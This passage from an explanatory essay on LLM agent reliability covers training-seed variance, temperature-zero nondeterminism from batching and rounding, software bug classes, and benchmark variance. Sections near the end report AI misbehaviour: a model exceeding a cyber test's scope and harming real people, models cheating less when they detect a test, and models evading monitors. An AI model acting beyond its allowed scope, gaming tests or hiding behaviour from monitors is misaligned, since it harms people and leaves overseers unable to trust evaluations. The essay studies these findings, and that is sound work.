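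How unequally a model treats its users can also vary with the seed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) examined how much worse speech models perform for some groups of speakers, such as those with a particular accent. With 460 hours of training data, changing the seed affected these gaps more than compressing the model did in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, it did so in only six. More data does not always reduce the seed's effect, which grew between 100 and 460 hours.

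### Few repeated runs at the largest scale

None of these experiments repeats the pretraining of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Such repeats are rare because they require so much computation. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models of seven billion weights, each taking about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics chip. All ten runs would have taken about 17 years on a single chip, and frontier models need far more computation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) mostly used one run per configuration even at three billion weights, because those experiments alone consumed about a trillion tokens. It tried three seeds on its most important configuration, and the main effect held up.

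A second full-size run also has little commercial value. It costs as much as the first, and if Jordan's result carries over, the new model will probably be no better on average. Developers can repeat the later stages more cheaply, but the experiments on speech, cities and jailbreaks suggest this would miss much of the variation.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) offer a way to estimate variation between training runs that takes less compute than repeating the run. They trained ten one-billion-weight models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied widely between these models also tended to fluctuate between the last saved versions of a single run (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). A developer with only one run can therefore tell which benchmark scores to distrust.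 But those saved versions all come from late in the same run, so they may share a weakness that another run would not have had.

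## Whether setting the temperature to zero makes failures repeatable

At a temperature of zero, the sampler always takes the token with the highest score, but two runs still often differ because real servers round their numbers and handle many requests at once. If random sampling were the only reason two runs differ, each q(x) would be 0 or 1, as for the programs of classical reliability theory, and a request that failed once would fail every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the ideal machine on which this would hold, with infinitely precise arithmetic and no outside interference.

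### Rounding and the order of addition

Horace He explained the cause in September 2025 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay published by an American AI company. As in training, rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Computers keep most numbers in floating-point form, which has room for only a fixed number of significant digits, so

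(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0,

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1,

where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to the huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first. When He's program added the same eight numbers in many random orders, it got 102 different totals.

A language model spends most of its time adding up long lists of products, and a graphics chip may add the same list in different orders. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a list of four numbers. If a request is alone on the chip, one part of the chip adds the first two numbers, another part adds the last two, and the chip combines the results. If four requests arrive together, there is enough work to keep every part busy, so a single part adds each list from left to right. If the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the chip rounds each result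 to three significant digits, the split sum is 1,010 and the left-to-right sum is 1,000.

A server processes requests together in batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so their traffic can change the last digits of a customer's token scores.

Usually this makes no difference to the text. Many servers use a 16-bit number format, bfloat16, in which 12.4375 and 12.5 are adjacent values. If the two leading tokens have these scores, their probabilities are about 48 and 52 percent, and a rounding difference of one or two steps is enough to reverse their order. The refund agent's "under" was four points ahead of "approved", or 64 such steps, so rounding is very unlikely to change that choice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the same pattern in measurements on several chips and models. The variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities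 near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Once a near-tie between two candidate tokens goes the other way, the model computes every later token from different text. Longer outputs have more near-ties, so they diverge more often. If each token had a one-in-1,000 chance of flipping, a 100-token answer would change about 10 percent of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 63 percent of the time.

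At temperature zero, a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers. The answers vary from a customer's point of view because they also depend on other people's requests, which are not part of her input. An older explanation is that the variation comes from the chip's parallel threads. If each thread adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first. Some operations do work this way, but according to Thinking Machines Lab, the calculations for generating text typically include none of them. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave results identical to the last bit. The older explanation can still be right for training, where a common way of calculating gradients does add numbers in the order in which threads finish.

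In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) repeated a set of maths problems at temperature zero with the same software, and fewer than 1 percent of the answers changed. Switching to a different program for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, changed the text of 52 to 55 percent of the answers, even though both programs implement the same mathematical operation.

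### One prompt, a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

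He then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, with batch-invariant ones. These add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever other requests are in the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because removing the suspected cause removed all the variation. But the experiment used one prompt and one model, so the count of 80 is weak evidence about other tasks. It also measured differences in wording rather than failures, because both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

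LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports a replication with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. The model answered the same prompts 50 times in changing batches. Ordinary serving produced up to 18 different outputs per prompt, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the load on a server also changes final answers. They gave 1,319 school maths problems to two models at temperature zero, sending the problems eight at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Most changes in wording therefore left the answer the same, but on a few problems, whether the model succeeded may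 have depended on how busy the server was.

### The price of identical answers

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot use the fastest order of addition for each batch size. Two systems from 2026 avoid much of this slowdown. CoRun processes each prompt alone and then fills every batch up to a constant size with dummy requests, so the ordinary fast kernels always add in the same order. Detent keeps many of the fast kernels but fixes in advance the settings that a server would otherwise choose based on the batch.

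| Method | Time compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, first version | 2.1 times |
| The same with a better attention kernel | 1.6 times |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.3 times on average |
| CoRun, one generation step | 1.7 times |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

Each method's developers measured these figures on a different workload, so the figures do not give a fair ranking of the methods. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took between 1.6 and 6.3 times as long as ordinary serving, depending on the load. A request that requires determinism can also slow down the other requests in its batch. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), ten ordinary requests produced a total of 845 tokens a second. When an eleventh request required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415.

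Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored work from an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore propose a broader definition of determinism. A system is deterministic if, with the same model and installation, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state get identical scores at every output position that both reach. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program. vLLM's mode passed every test with Llama-3.1-8B, but both programs failed in every category with Gemma3-4B. In the batch test, vLLM's scores matched in 193 or 242 of 296 comparisons, depending on the attention software.

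Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It has computer-checked proofs that its scores do not depend on scheduling or stored work, but the proofs assume, among other things, that the compiler is correct. Vosti is slower than the ordinary modes of both programs.

Such guarantees cover only one installation. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, number format and kernel version from their guarantee, so a software update can make an old failure disappear or create a new one.

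Customers who use a model over the internet have less control. *GYROval* (2026) notes that hosted services don't guarantee determinism, and quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that "results will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero. Some models don't let customers set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets a non-default temperature. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation states that the model ignores custom temperature values.

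### What an agent reads while it works

A deterministic model repeats its output only if it receives the same text, and much of an agent's text comes from its surroundings. A refund agent may read today's date, the status of an order and the shop's returns page. It can handle a message correctly on the last day of the return period and fail on the same message the next morning. The order system may also respond too slowly on one run but not the next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that their coding agents still varied at temperature zero, and they mention tool execution and timing as possible sources. To replay a failed case exactly, the shop would have to record everything the tools returned and feed it back to the agent.

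Repeated runs of an agent can diverge even before a tool returns a result. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool-using tasks in Polish, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. A preliminary check on one simple task produced the same output twice, but across the full set of tasks, only 100 of 180 pairs of repeated runs were identical. In 43 of the other 80 pairs, the outputs already differed at the agent's first step, before any tool had returned a result. The paper gives rounding as a likely cause but does not confirm it.

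### Repeatable failures are no rarer

Repeatability helps most with diagnosis. If a refund request fails 1.8 percent of the time, a developer has to run it about 56 times on average to see the failure again. On a deterministic system with the original seed and tool responses, one run reproduces it, and she can examine each step. Verma recommends using exact replay only when somebody needs identical tokens, for instance to find a bug or audit a decision. Most evaluations need only a stable success rate. LMSYS likewise recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

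Exact replay can also mislead the developer. Suppose she adds a sentence to the agent's instructions and the failed request now succeeds. The new sentence changes the model's input, so the success may only reflect a fresh draw. A useless change would appear to work 98 percent of the time. To show that the failure has become less likely, she has to test many seeds or many similar requests.

Determinism does not reduce the number of failures. Qin and colleagues explicitly leave correctness out of their definition, so a system that always gives the same wrong answer satisfies it. In the maths test by Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved between 1,236 and 1,240 problems with ordinary serving, depending on the load, and 1,235 in SGLang's deterministic mode. Verma obtained a similar result by switching the reuse of stored work on and off, which changed the text of 34 to 47 percent of answers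 across three models. Between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of the problems went from right to wrong, and 1.1 to 2.9 percent from wrong to right.

However, determinism during training can produce a better model. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the attempts and another adjusts the weights, and rounding differences between the two can destabilize training. When Xin and colleagues trained a small model with ordinary serving software, its reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436. When both programs used identical arithmetic, training remained stable and the reward reached 0.843.

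### Accuracy at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero can change how often a model fails. If the result depends on one token with two options, a temperature of zero rounds the success probability p(x) to 0 or 1, so a 60 percent success rate on a question becomes 100 percent, and a 40 percent rate becomes 0.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how setting the temperature to zero changes the average score on a true-or-false test. If the model's ch ​ance of sampling the correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the average stays at one half. If it is spread evenly between one third and 1, the average rises from 67 to 75 percent. By the same calculation, harder questions with chances spread evenly between 0 and two thirds would lower the average from 33 to 25 percent.

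Setting the temperature to zero does not make the score more certain either. If p(x), the probability of a correct answer to question x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at a temperature of 1, the score for a single answer to a randomly chosen question has a variance of 1/4 at both temperatures. At a temperature of 1, sampling contributes 1/6 and differences between questions contribute 1/12. At zero, the whole 1/4 comes from differences between questions. Testers can reduce the variance from sampling by asking each question several times, but they can reduce the rest only by adding questions. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to get a steadier score.

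A model that always picks the likeliest token can start repeating itself in long answers. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per weight. At temperature zero, it got 60.6 percent of the answers right and looped in 28.8 percent of its outputs. At 0.6, accuracy rose to 65.0 percent and looping fell to 18.0 percent. A smaller compressed model scored only 16 to 17 percent at either setting. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1 for all Gemini 3 models because lower values may cause looping or worse results on hard problems. The effect depends on the model. Among the coding agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview did much worse at zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well.

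### The seed as one more input

A developer can get repeatable output without lowering the temperature. A sampler's random numbers are pseudo-random, so the same seed produces the same draws. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a separate sampling seed for each request. The sampler divides each token's score by the temperature, adds a random bonus calculated from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. The bonuses follow a distribution that gives each token exactly its usual probability of being picked. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers with their own seeded system at a temperature of 1, then replayed them in different batches and found that every replay was bitwise identical to the original.

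They describe a server's output with a formula that, in simplified form, is

output = F(x, u, M, D, B),

where x is the prompt, u the sampling seed, M the model, D the installation with its settings, and B the state of the batch. Batch invariance means that B has no effect. For a given model and installation, each pair of prompt and seed then either always fails or never fails. The per-input failure probability q(x) becomes the share of seeds that fail on x. The model's tendency to fail is the same as before, but the chance now lies in the choice of seed.

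Suppose the shop calculates the seed from the text of each message, so the same message always gets the same seed. It receives 10,000 differently worded routine requests, each with a 1.8 percent probability of failure. With fresh random draws, about 180 would fail, and a second run would produce a mostly different set of failures. With calculated seeds, about 180 still fail, but the same ones fail on every run. A customer who resends her failed message word for word will fail again. If she adds "please", the text and the seed both change, and she has a 98.2 percent chance of success.

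The agent now fits the classical picture of a program with a fixed set of failing inputs, and its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is still about 1.8 percent. Small differences in wording now determine which messages fail, as random sampling did before. The failures need not share a cause that a programmer could correct, as they would if the agent consistently mishandled gift returns, so the remedy is to lower the overall failure rate.

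Using one seed for every request would be riskier, because some samplers may then use the same random number at a given point in every reply. If all replies begin with "Your refund is" and the next token has nearly the same scores each time, an unlucky number would produce "approved" for almost every customer, and any other number would produce it for almost none.

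## Whether learned components fit the Bohrbug, Heisenbug and Mandelbug classes

When a program fails, a developer usually runs it again on the same input. She can trace the cause if the failure recurs, but otherwise she may never find it. Programmers have separate names for bugs that recur reliably and bugs that don't, because the two need different remedies. They invented these names for hand-written code, and the names fit the behaviour of a trained network less well.

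### The names and their definitions

Jim Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, conjectured that most faults left in mature software are "soft", meaning that the failed operation usually succeeds if the program returns to a clean state and tries again. Reviews and tests have already removed most of the hard faults, which fail every time. The remaining faults depend on rare circumstances, such as full storage or a race condition, where the result depends on which of two processes acts first. A retry works because those circumstances have changed slightly. Gray called the hard faults Bohrbugs, after Niels Bohr's simple, solid model of the atom, and the soft ones Heisenbugs, after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

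Later researchers mostly use a different definition. Grottke and Trivedi divided bugs by how complex the conditions are that activate a fault and turn it into a failure (Du, Sui and colleagues, 2022, *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in Deep Learning Frameworks*). A Bohrbug has simple conditions, so anyone who recreates them will see the failure again. A Mandelbug, named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, has complex conditions. The failure may come long after the fault becomes active, or it may depend on other software, timing or the order of events.

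Some Mandelbugs are age-related, meaning that the program fails more often the longer it runs. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) gives the Patriot missile-defence system as a typical example. A rounding error in its timekeeping grew while the system stayed on, and in February 1991 Patriot failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. A reboot, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

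"Heisenbug" also has an older meaning. Bruce Lindsay, an engineer who was there when the term originated, describes it as a bug that goes away when somebody looks for it (quoted in Open Query's *Interesting article on RDBMS & Heisenbugs*). For example, turning on tracing can change the timing or the layout of memory and stop the failure. Gray mentions this effect too, but he counted every fault that a retry overcame as a Heisenbug.

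The definitions do not always agree. For example, Du and colleagues list a Mandelbug that made MXNet, a program for building neural networks, crash whenever someone loaded a certain kind of older model more than twice. They classed it as a Mandelbug because of the delay between the fault and the crash, although the crash sounds perfectly repeatable. Chillarege (2011) complains in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study* that the current definitions cause confusion.

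### A remedy for each class

Engineers tolerate the confusion because each class suggests a remedy. They can reproduce a Bohrbug, find the faulty code and correct it. Grottke, Kim and colleagues (2016) argue in *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs* that ordinary testing is much less effective against Mandelbugs, but that recovery is possible because these bugs are hard to reproduce. The system can retry the operation or hand it to another copy of the program. If the bug is aging-related, operators can restart the program before it fails.

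*The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) distinguishes between direct factors, which are all a Bohrbug needs, and indirect factors, at least one of which must be present for a Mandelbug. Tests that systematically combine factors can find Mandelbugs too, if the indirect factors are present during testing. For example, a team that always tests on an idle server will miss a bug that occurs only on a busy one.

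### How common the classes are

Gray tested his conjecture on the spooler, a program that ran as pairs of processes on several dozen Tandem systems. If one process detected a fault and stopped, its partner retried the operation. Both processes failed in only one of 132 cases, so by his definition the other 131 were Heisenbugs. The count covers only faults that the process detected. A process that produced a wrong result without detecting it would not have stopped, so its partner would not have retried the operation.

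Other studies found far fewer soft faults. Chillarege estimated that Mandelbugs made up about 20 to 40 percent of the bugs in a product already in use, similar to the share in a study of NASA software. Du, Xiao and Sui, in *Fault Triggers in the TensorFlow Framework*, examined 2,285 bug reports on TensorFlow, Google's software for building and training neural networks. About 950 of the reports described real bugs, and 78 percent of these were Bohrbugs. When Du and colleagues added reports on MXNet and PaddlePaddle, two similar programs, they found that Bohrbugs made up more than two thirds of the real bugs in each and that Mandelbugs took longer to fix.

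Much of the gap between Gray and the others probably comes from what they counted. Gray counted failures in a finished product, so a bug that caused 50 failures would count 50 times. The TensorFlow study counted separate bugs in reports that developers had closed. It left out the 13 percent of reports with too little information, and a bug that nobody can reproduce is likely to be among them. Gray's explanation implies that the share of soft faults should rise as a product ages and its hard faults disappear. But in Chillarege's case study, the share of Mandelbugs seemed to fall, though he warns against generalising from one product.

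None of these figures describes what a neural network has learned. A bug in TensorFlow, which multiplies matrices and adjusts weights, might crash the training program or apply the wrong formula. But a network can mistake a pedestrian for a shadow even when TensorFlow does every calculation correctly. In *AIFaultBench*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026) collected 770 bugs from a wider range of AI software, including language-model applications and agents, and reproduced 652 (85 percent) under recorded conditions. These are also bugs in software systems, so a shop can't use the result to estimate what share of its refund agent's mistakes would recur.

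### Five failures of learned behaviour

The table applies the classes to failures that the refund agent might have.

| Failure | Best-fitting class | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It fails on every run for one input | Bohrbug | Retrain the model, or send such requests to a person |
| Its output flips with server load | Mandelbug | Make the arithmetic independent of load, and train the model to favour the right answer more clearly |
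| It fails in 3 percent of samples | Heisenbug in Gray's sense, but only by its response to a retry | Retry with a new seed if a check catches the failure, or lower the probability of failure |
| It appears after one training run and not another | Bohrbug in the affected model, no class for the training recipe | Test every new model |
| It changes when the model suspects a test | Heisenbug in Lindsay's sense | Make tests resemble real use, and measure failures in use |

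The model that mishandles every gift return is the easiest to classify because its failure recurs under simple conditions, like a Bohrbug, although there is no faulty line of code to correct. Other repeatable failures are harder to place. An image classifier may get one photograph wrong on every run because of a particular combination of hundreds of pixels. This failure is repeatable, like a Bohrbug, but it depends on conditions as complex as a Mandelbug's. In conventional software, failures with simple conditions are usually easy to repeat, so engineers rarely have to choose between classifying a failure by its repeatability and by the complexity of its conditions.

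An output that changes with server load fits the definition of a Mandelbug well, because it looks random to the customer although the full state of the server determines it. Batch-invariant arithmetic removes the dependence on load, but two tokens still have nearly equal probabilities. The agent may now choose the wrong one every time, which would make the failure a Bohrbug.

A long conversation can produce something like an aging-related bug. For example, an agent might misread an order number early on, and the mistake then stays in the text it uses for every later answer. Starting a new session clears the text, much as rebooting the Patriot system reset its clock.

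A failure in 3 percent of samples meets Gray's test for a soft fault, because a retry usually succeeds, but his explanation of why retries work does not apply. A retry overcomes a race condition because the timing has changed. With sampling, the second attempt can differ even if everything outside the sampler stays the same. According to *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems*, a Mandelbug only appears non-deterministic because its causes are so complex and obscure. Here the immediate cause is simply that the model assigned the wrong outputs a combined probability of 3 percent and the sampler drew one of them.

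For a retry to help, it must also use a new random draw. Gray describes a design in which two processors carry out the same instructions in lockstep. This protects against a broken processor but not against a Heisenbug, because both processors run into the bug at the same moment. Similarly, a deterministic server that retries a request with the same seed will repeat the failure.

Some failures also do too much damage for a retry to fix. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of its model Claude Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the testers had left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, it acted beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Another run would probably have stayed within that scope,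 but it would not have undone the harm.

The classes don't cover failures that depend on the training run, because they describe how an existing fault leads to a failure, while the training seed determines whether the fault exists at all. The failure on gift returns is a Bohrbug in the model with the blind spot, but the sound model doesn't have the fault. A developer could treat retraining as an expensive retry, but the new model may have the same fault, as the jailbreaks that carried over between pretraining runs suggest.

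### Failures that change under test

Here, a model suspects a test if its reasoning or internal state treats the situation as one. The resulting failures closely resemble Lindsay's Heisenbug, because they can disappear when somebody looks for them. The LessWrong forum user peralice (2026) reports an example in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. On a task designed to tempt it to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the results tentative, and chose the line because an earlier experiment had suggested that this change would be especially revealing. If the 34 percent rate held in real use, a tester who announced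 the test would underestimate the problem by a factor of about five.

The failure can also become more frequent during testing. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents from six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true purpose or a false one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. An agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in ordinary work.

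Suspecting that other people are not real can have a similar effect. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the attacks, and the researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

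These results suggest a different mechanism from the one in Lindsay's account, in which tracing disturbs a program by accident, through timing or memory. A language model's output depends on the content of its input, which may include signs of a test, such as a line about a benchmark or a customer with an implausible name. The failure rate may be stable for the exact text of the test. But real customers send different text, so the test estimates q(x) for inputs outside the operational profile, however many times it is run.

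Testers also cannot rely on a model to write down its suspicion that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. Reporting on the same research, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 says in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. It adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing could presumably also recognise a test without mentioning it.

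Anthropic also looks for such awareness in the model's internal states. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Testers need that estimate to correct a measured failure rate. Hsu and Arnesen describe a more direct approach at OpenAI, which has begun to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in use.

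### Causes that nobody can correct

All the classes apply only to faults that somebody could in principle find. Hatton defines a fault as a deficiency whose correction prevents the system from failing in the same way again. Finding a fault can be hard even in ordinary code. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* shows a compiler, a program that translates code for the computer, that held 42,991 variables linked by 44,290 references at one moment in its run. A single faulty reference could make it crash, but an expert who finds that reference can trace it back to the code that created it.

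The same work defines a cause in the usual way, as an earlier event without which the later one would not have happened. This definition yields far too many causes when applied to a network. If the wrong token leads by a small margin, a slight change to any of a great many weights would put the right token ahead, so each of those weights is a cause of the failure. But after one of them is changed, the agent may still fail on a slightly reworded request, so the weight is not a fault in Hatton's sense. The sampler's unlucky draw is also a cause but not a defect, because the sampler is supposed to draw at random.

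Sometimes a correctable fault lies outside the model. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) studies 255 bugs in agent software that appear only when a model behaves in a certain way and the harness, the ordinary code around the model, handles that behaviour badly. Developers may fix either the model's behaviour or the harness. If the refund agent writes "approved" for an amount above the limit, the harness can check the amount and block the payment. This repair has a definite location and works whatever caused the model to write "approved". It helps only where a programmer can state the rule, and "do not send the money to the wrong person" is harder to check than a limit.

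### Classes defined by the failure rate

A defender of the scheme could define the classes without reference to causes, using q(x), the share of runs that fail on input x. A failure would be a Bohrbug if q(x) is 1 and soft if q(x) is between 0 and 1. Gray did much the same with the spooler when he classified each fault by whether the retry failed, without finding its cause. The definition works for both networks and code, and q(x) directly shows whether a retry is worthwhile.

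However, the class would then depend on the settings as much as on the model. A soft failure, which occurs on only some runs when seeds are random, would become a Bohrbug or disappear on a deterministic server with a fixed seed. The definition also omits the training run. Finally, a failure probability q(x) measured in a test that is easy to recognize as one may not hold in use.

Failures with the same rate can also need different remedies. Suppose three messages each fail 3 percent of the time, one because of sampling, one because of heavy server load and one because the order system sometimes responds too slowly. An immediate retry will usually succeed for the first message but may not help the other two, because the server will probably still be busy and the order system still slow a second later.

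The failure rate is more useful as the start of a diagnosis. A developer can measure q(x), then change the seed, the load, the tools' responses or the signs that the run is a test, one at a time, and see which changes affect the rate. Any factor that does is a cause in the ordinary sense and suggests where to intervene, even if nobody can identify the weights involved. The method takes many runs when failures are rare. The developer would need about 1,000 runs under each condition to have a 90 percent chance of detecting that heavy load raises the failure rate from 3 to 6 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

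## How failure varies between inputs and between repeated runs

Classical reliability theorists expect the per-input failure probability q(x) to be 0 or 1 for every input, while researchers who sample language models expect many values in between. Testers can find out how closely a particular agent matches either expectation by running it more than once on each of many tasks. The answer affects whether a retry is worthwhile and how to use a test budget. It also matters for rare failures, which a test with thousands of inputs can miss.

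### Two parts of the variance

Suppose testers draw M tasks at random from all the tasks they care about and run the agent N times on each. The agent succeeds on task i with probability p_i, and the average of p over all tasks is μ, which is the same as pass@1. The success rate that testers observe on one task varies for two reasons:

- N runs are a limited sample. For a given p_i, the observed rate has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/N, like the share of heads in N tosses of a biased coin.
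- Another draw would have brought a harder or easier task. The probabilities themselves have a variance between tasks, called τ².

The law of total variance adds the average of the first part to the second. The benchmark score is an average over M independent tasks, so its variance is M times smaller. Milletarì and Kundu therefore obtain

variance of the score = (τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N)/M,

where E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(1 − p) over tasks.

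With one run per task, the two parts add up to μ(1 − μ), whatever their sizes, so a single run cannot separate them. Two runs can. Pass^2 is the average of p², and a variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. It follows that

τ² = pass^2 − (pass@1)²,

E[p(1 − p)] = pass@1 − pass^2.

The table applies this to Agents A and B from the discussion of pass^k. Both succeed 80 percent of the time, but Agent A has the same chance on every task, while Agent B always solves the same tasks. Agent C is in between. The counts are those expected from two runs on each of 1,000 tasks.

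| Agent | Both runs succeed | One succeeds | Both fail | τ² | E[p(1 − p)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 640 | 320 | 40 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0.16 | 0 |
| C | 720 | 160 | 120 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

For Agent C, pass^2 is 0.72 and the square of pass@1 is 0.64, so τ² is 0.08, half of the total variance of 0.16. The quickest way to see the split is to count the tasks that passed one run and failed the other, because half their share of all tasks equals E[p(1 − p)].

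Two runs per task are enough only if there are many tasks. With 20 tasks, Agent C would have about three mixed results, give or take two, which is too imprecise to be of much use. The runs also need different random draws. On a deterministic server with a fixed seed, both runs would always give the same result, and every agent would look like Agent B.

### New tasks or more repeats

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed total of B runs between new tasks and repeats. Since B = M × N, the variance of the score is τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/B. For a fixed B, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as M grows. If new tasks are freely available, testers can therefore estimate an agent's average success rate most precisely by running B different tasks once each.

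With Agent C and 1,000 runs, the standard error of the score is:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 50 | 6.4 points |

Testers can seriously overstate their precision if they count repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing each task's success probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, and more runs of the same 20 tasks would have kept shrinking that figure.

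In practice, somebody has to write each new task and a way of grading it. If a new task costs C and a run costs c, testers reach a given precision most cheaply with about

N = √((C/c) × E[p(1 − p)]/τ²)

runs per task. If a task costs $100 to prepare and $1 to run, and the two parts of the variance are equal, the best number is ten. For an agent whose results almost always repeat, with E[p(1 − p)] only a ninth of τ², it is about three.

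Repeated runs are also worthwhile when the goal is to measure performance on a specific set of tasks. A shop that handles the same six kinds of refund every day wants to know the success rate on those six, and it can measure that rate as precisely as it likes by running enough repeats. Repeats also help developers compare two agents on one fixed benchmark, because a hard task lowers both scores and so has little effect on the difference. Milletarì and Kundu used 104 banking-support tasks to compare a Qwen model before and after further training. The separate scores had standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points, but the difference between them, 14.5 points, had a standard error of 1.2.

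The average in that comparison combines a higher success rate on 69 of the banking tasks with a lower one on 28. Across all five business settings in the benchmark, the trained model was clearly better at pass@1, but its advantage was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and almost disappeared at pass@20. Training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

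The formula assumes that testers draw tasks independently from the population of tasks the agent will meet in use. If the test tasks are unlike those, adding more such tasks or more repeats will not help.

### The same 500 programming tasks, ten times over

Bjarnason and colleagues collected the largest set of repeated runs. They tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. Each task is to fix a reported problem in real open-source software, and the agent succeeds if its fix passes automated tests.

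The agents' results lie well between the two extremes. The table shows results for DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature, in the harness its developers used to train it. The other rows are calculated for hypothetical agents with the same pass@1.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
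| Every task always or never solved | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

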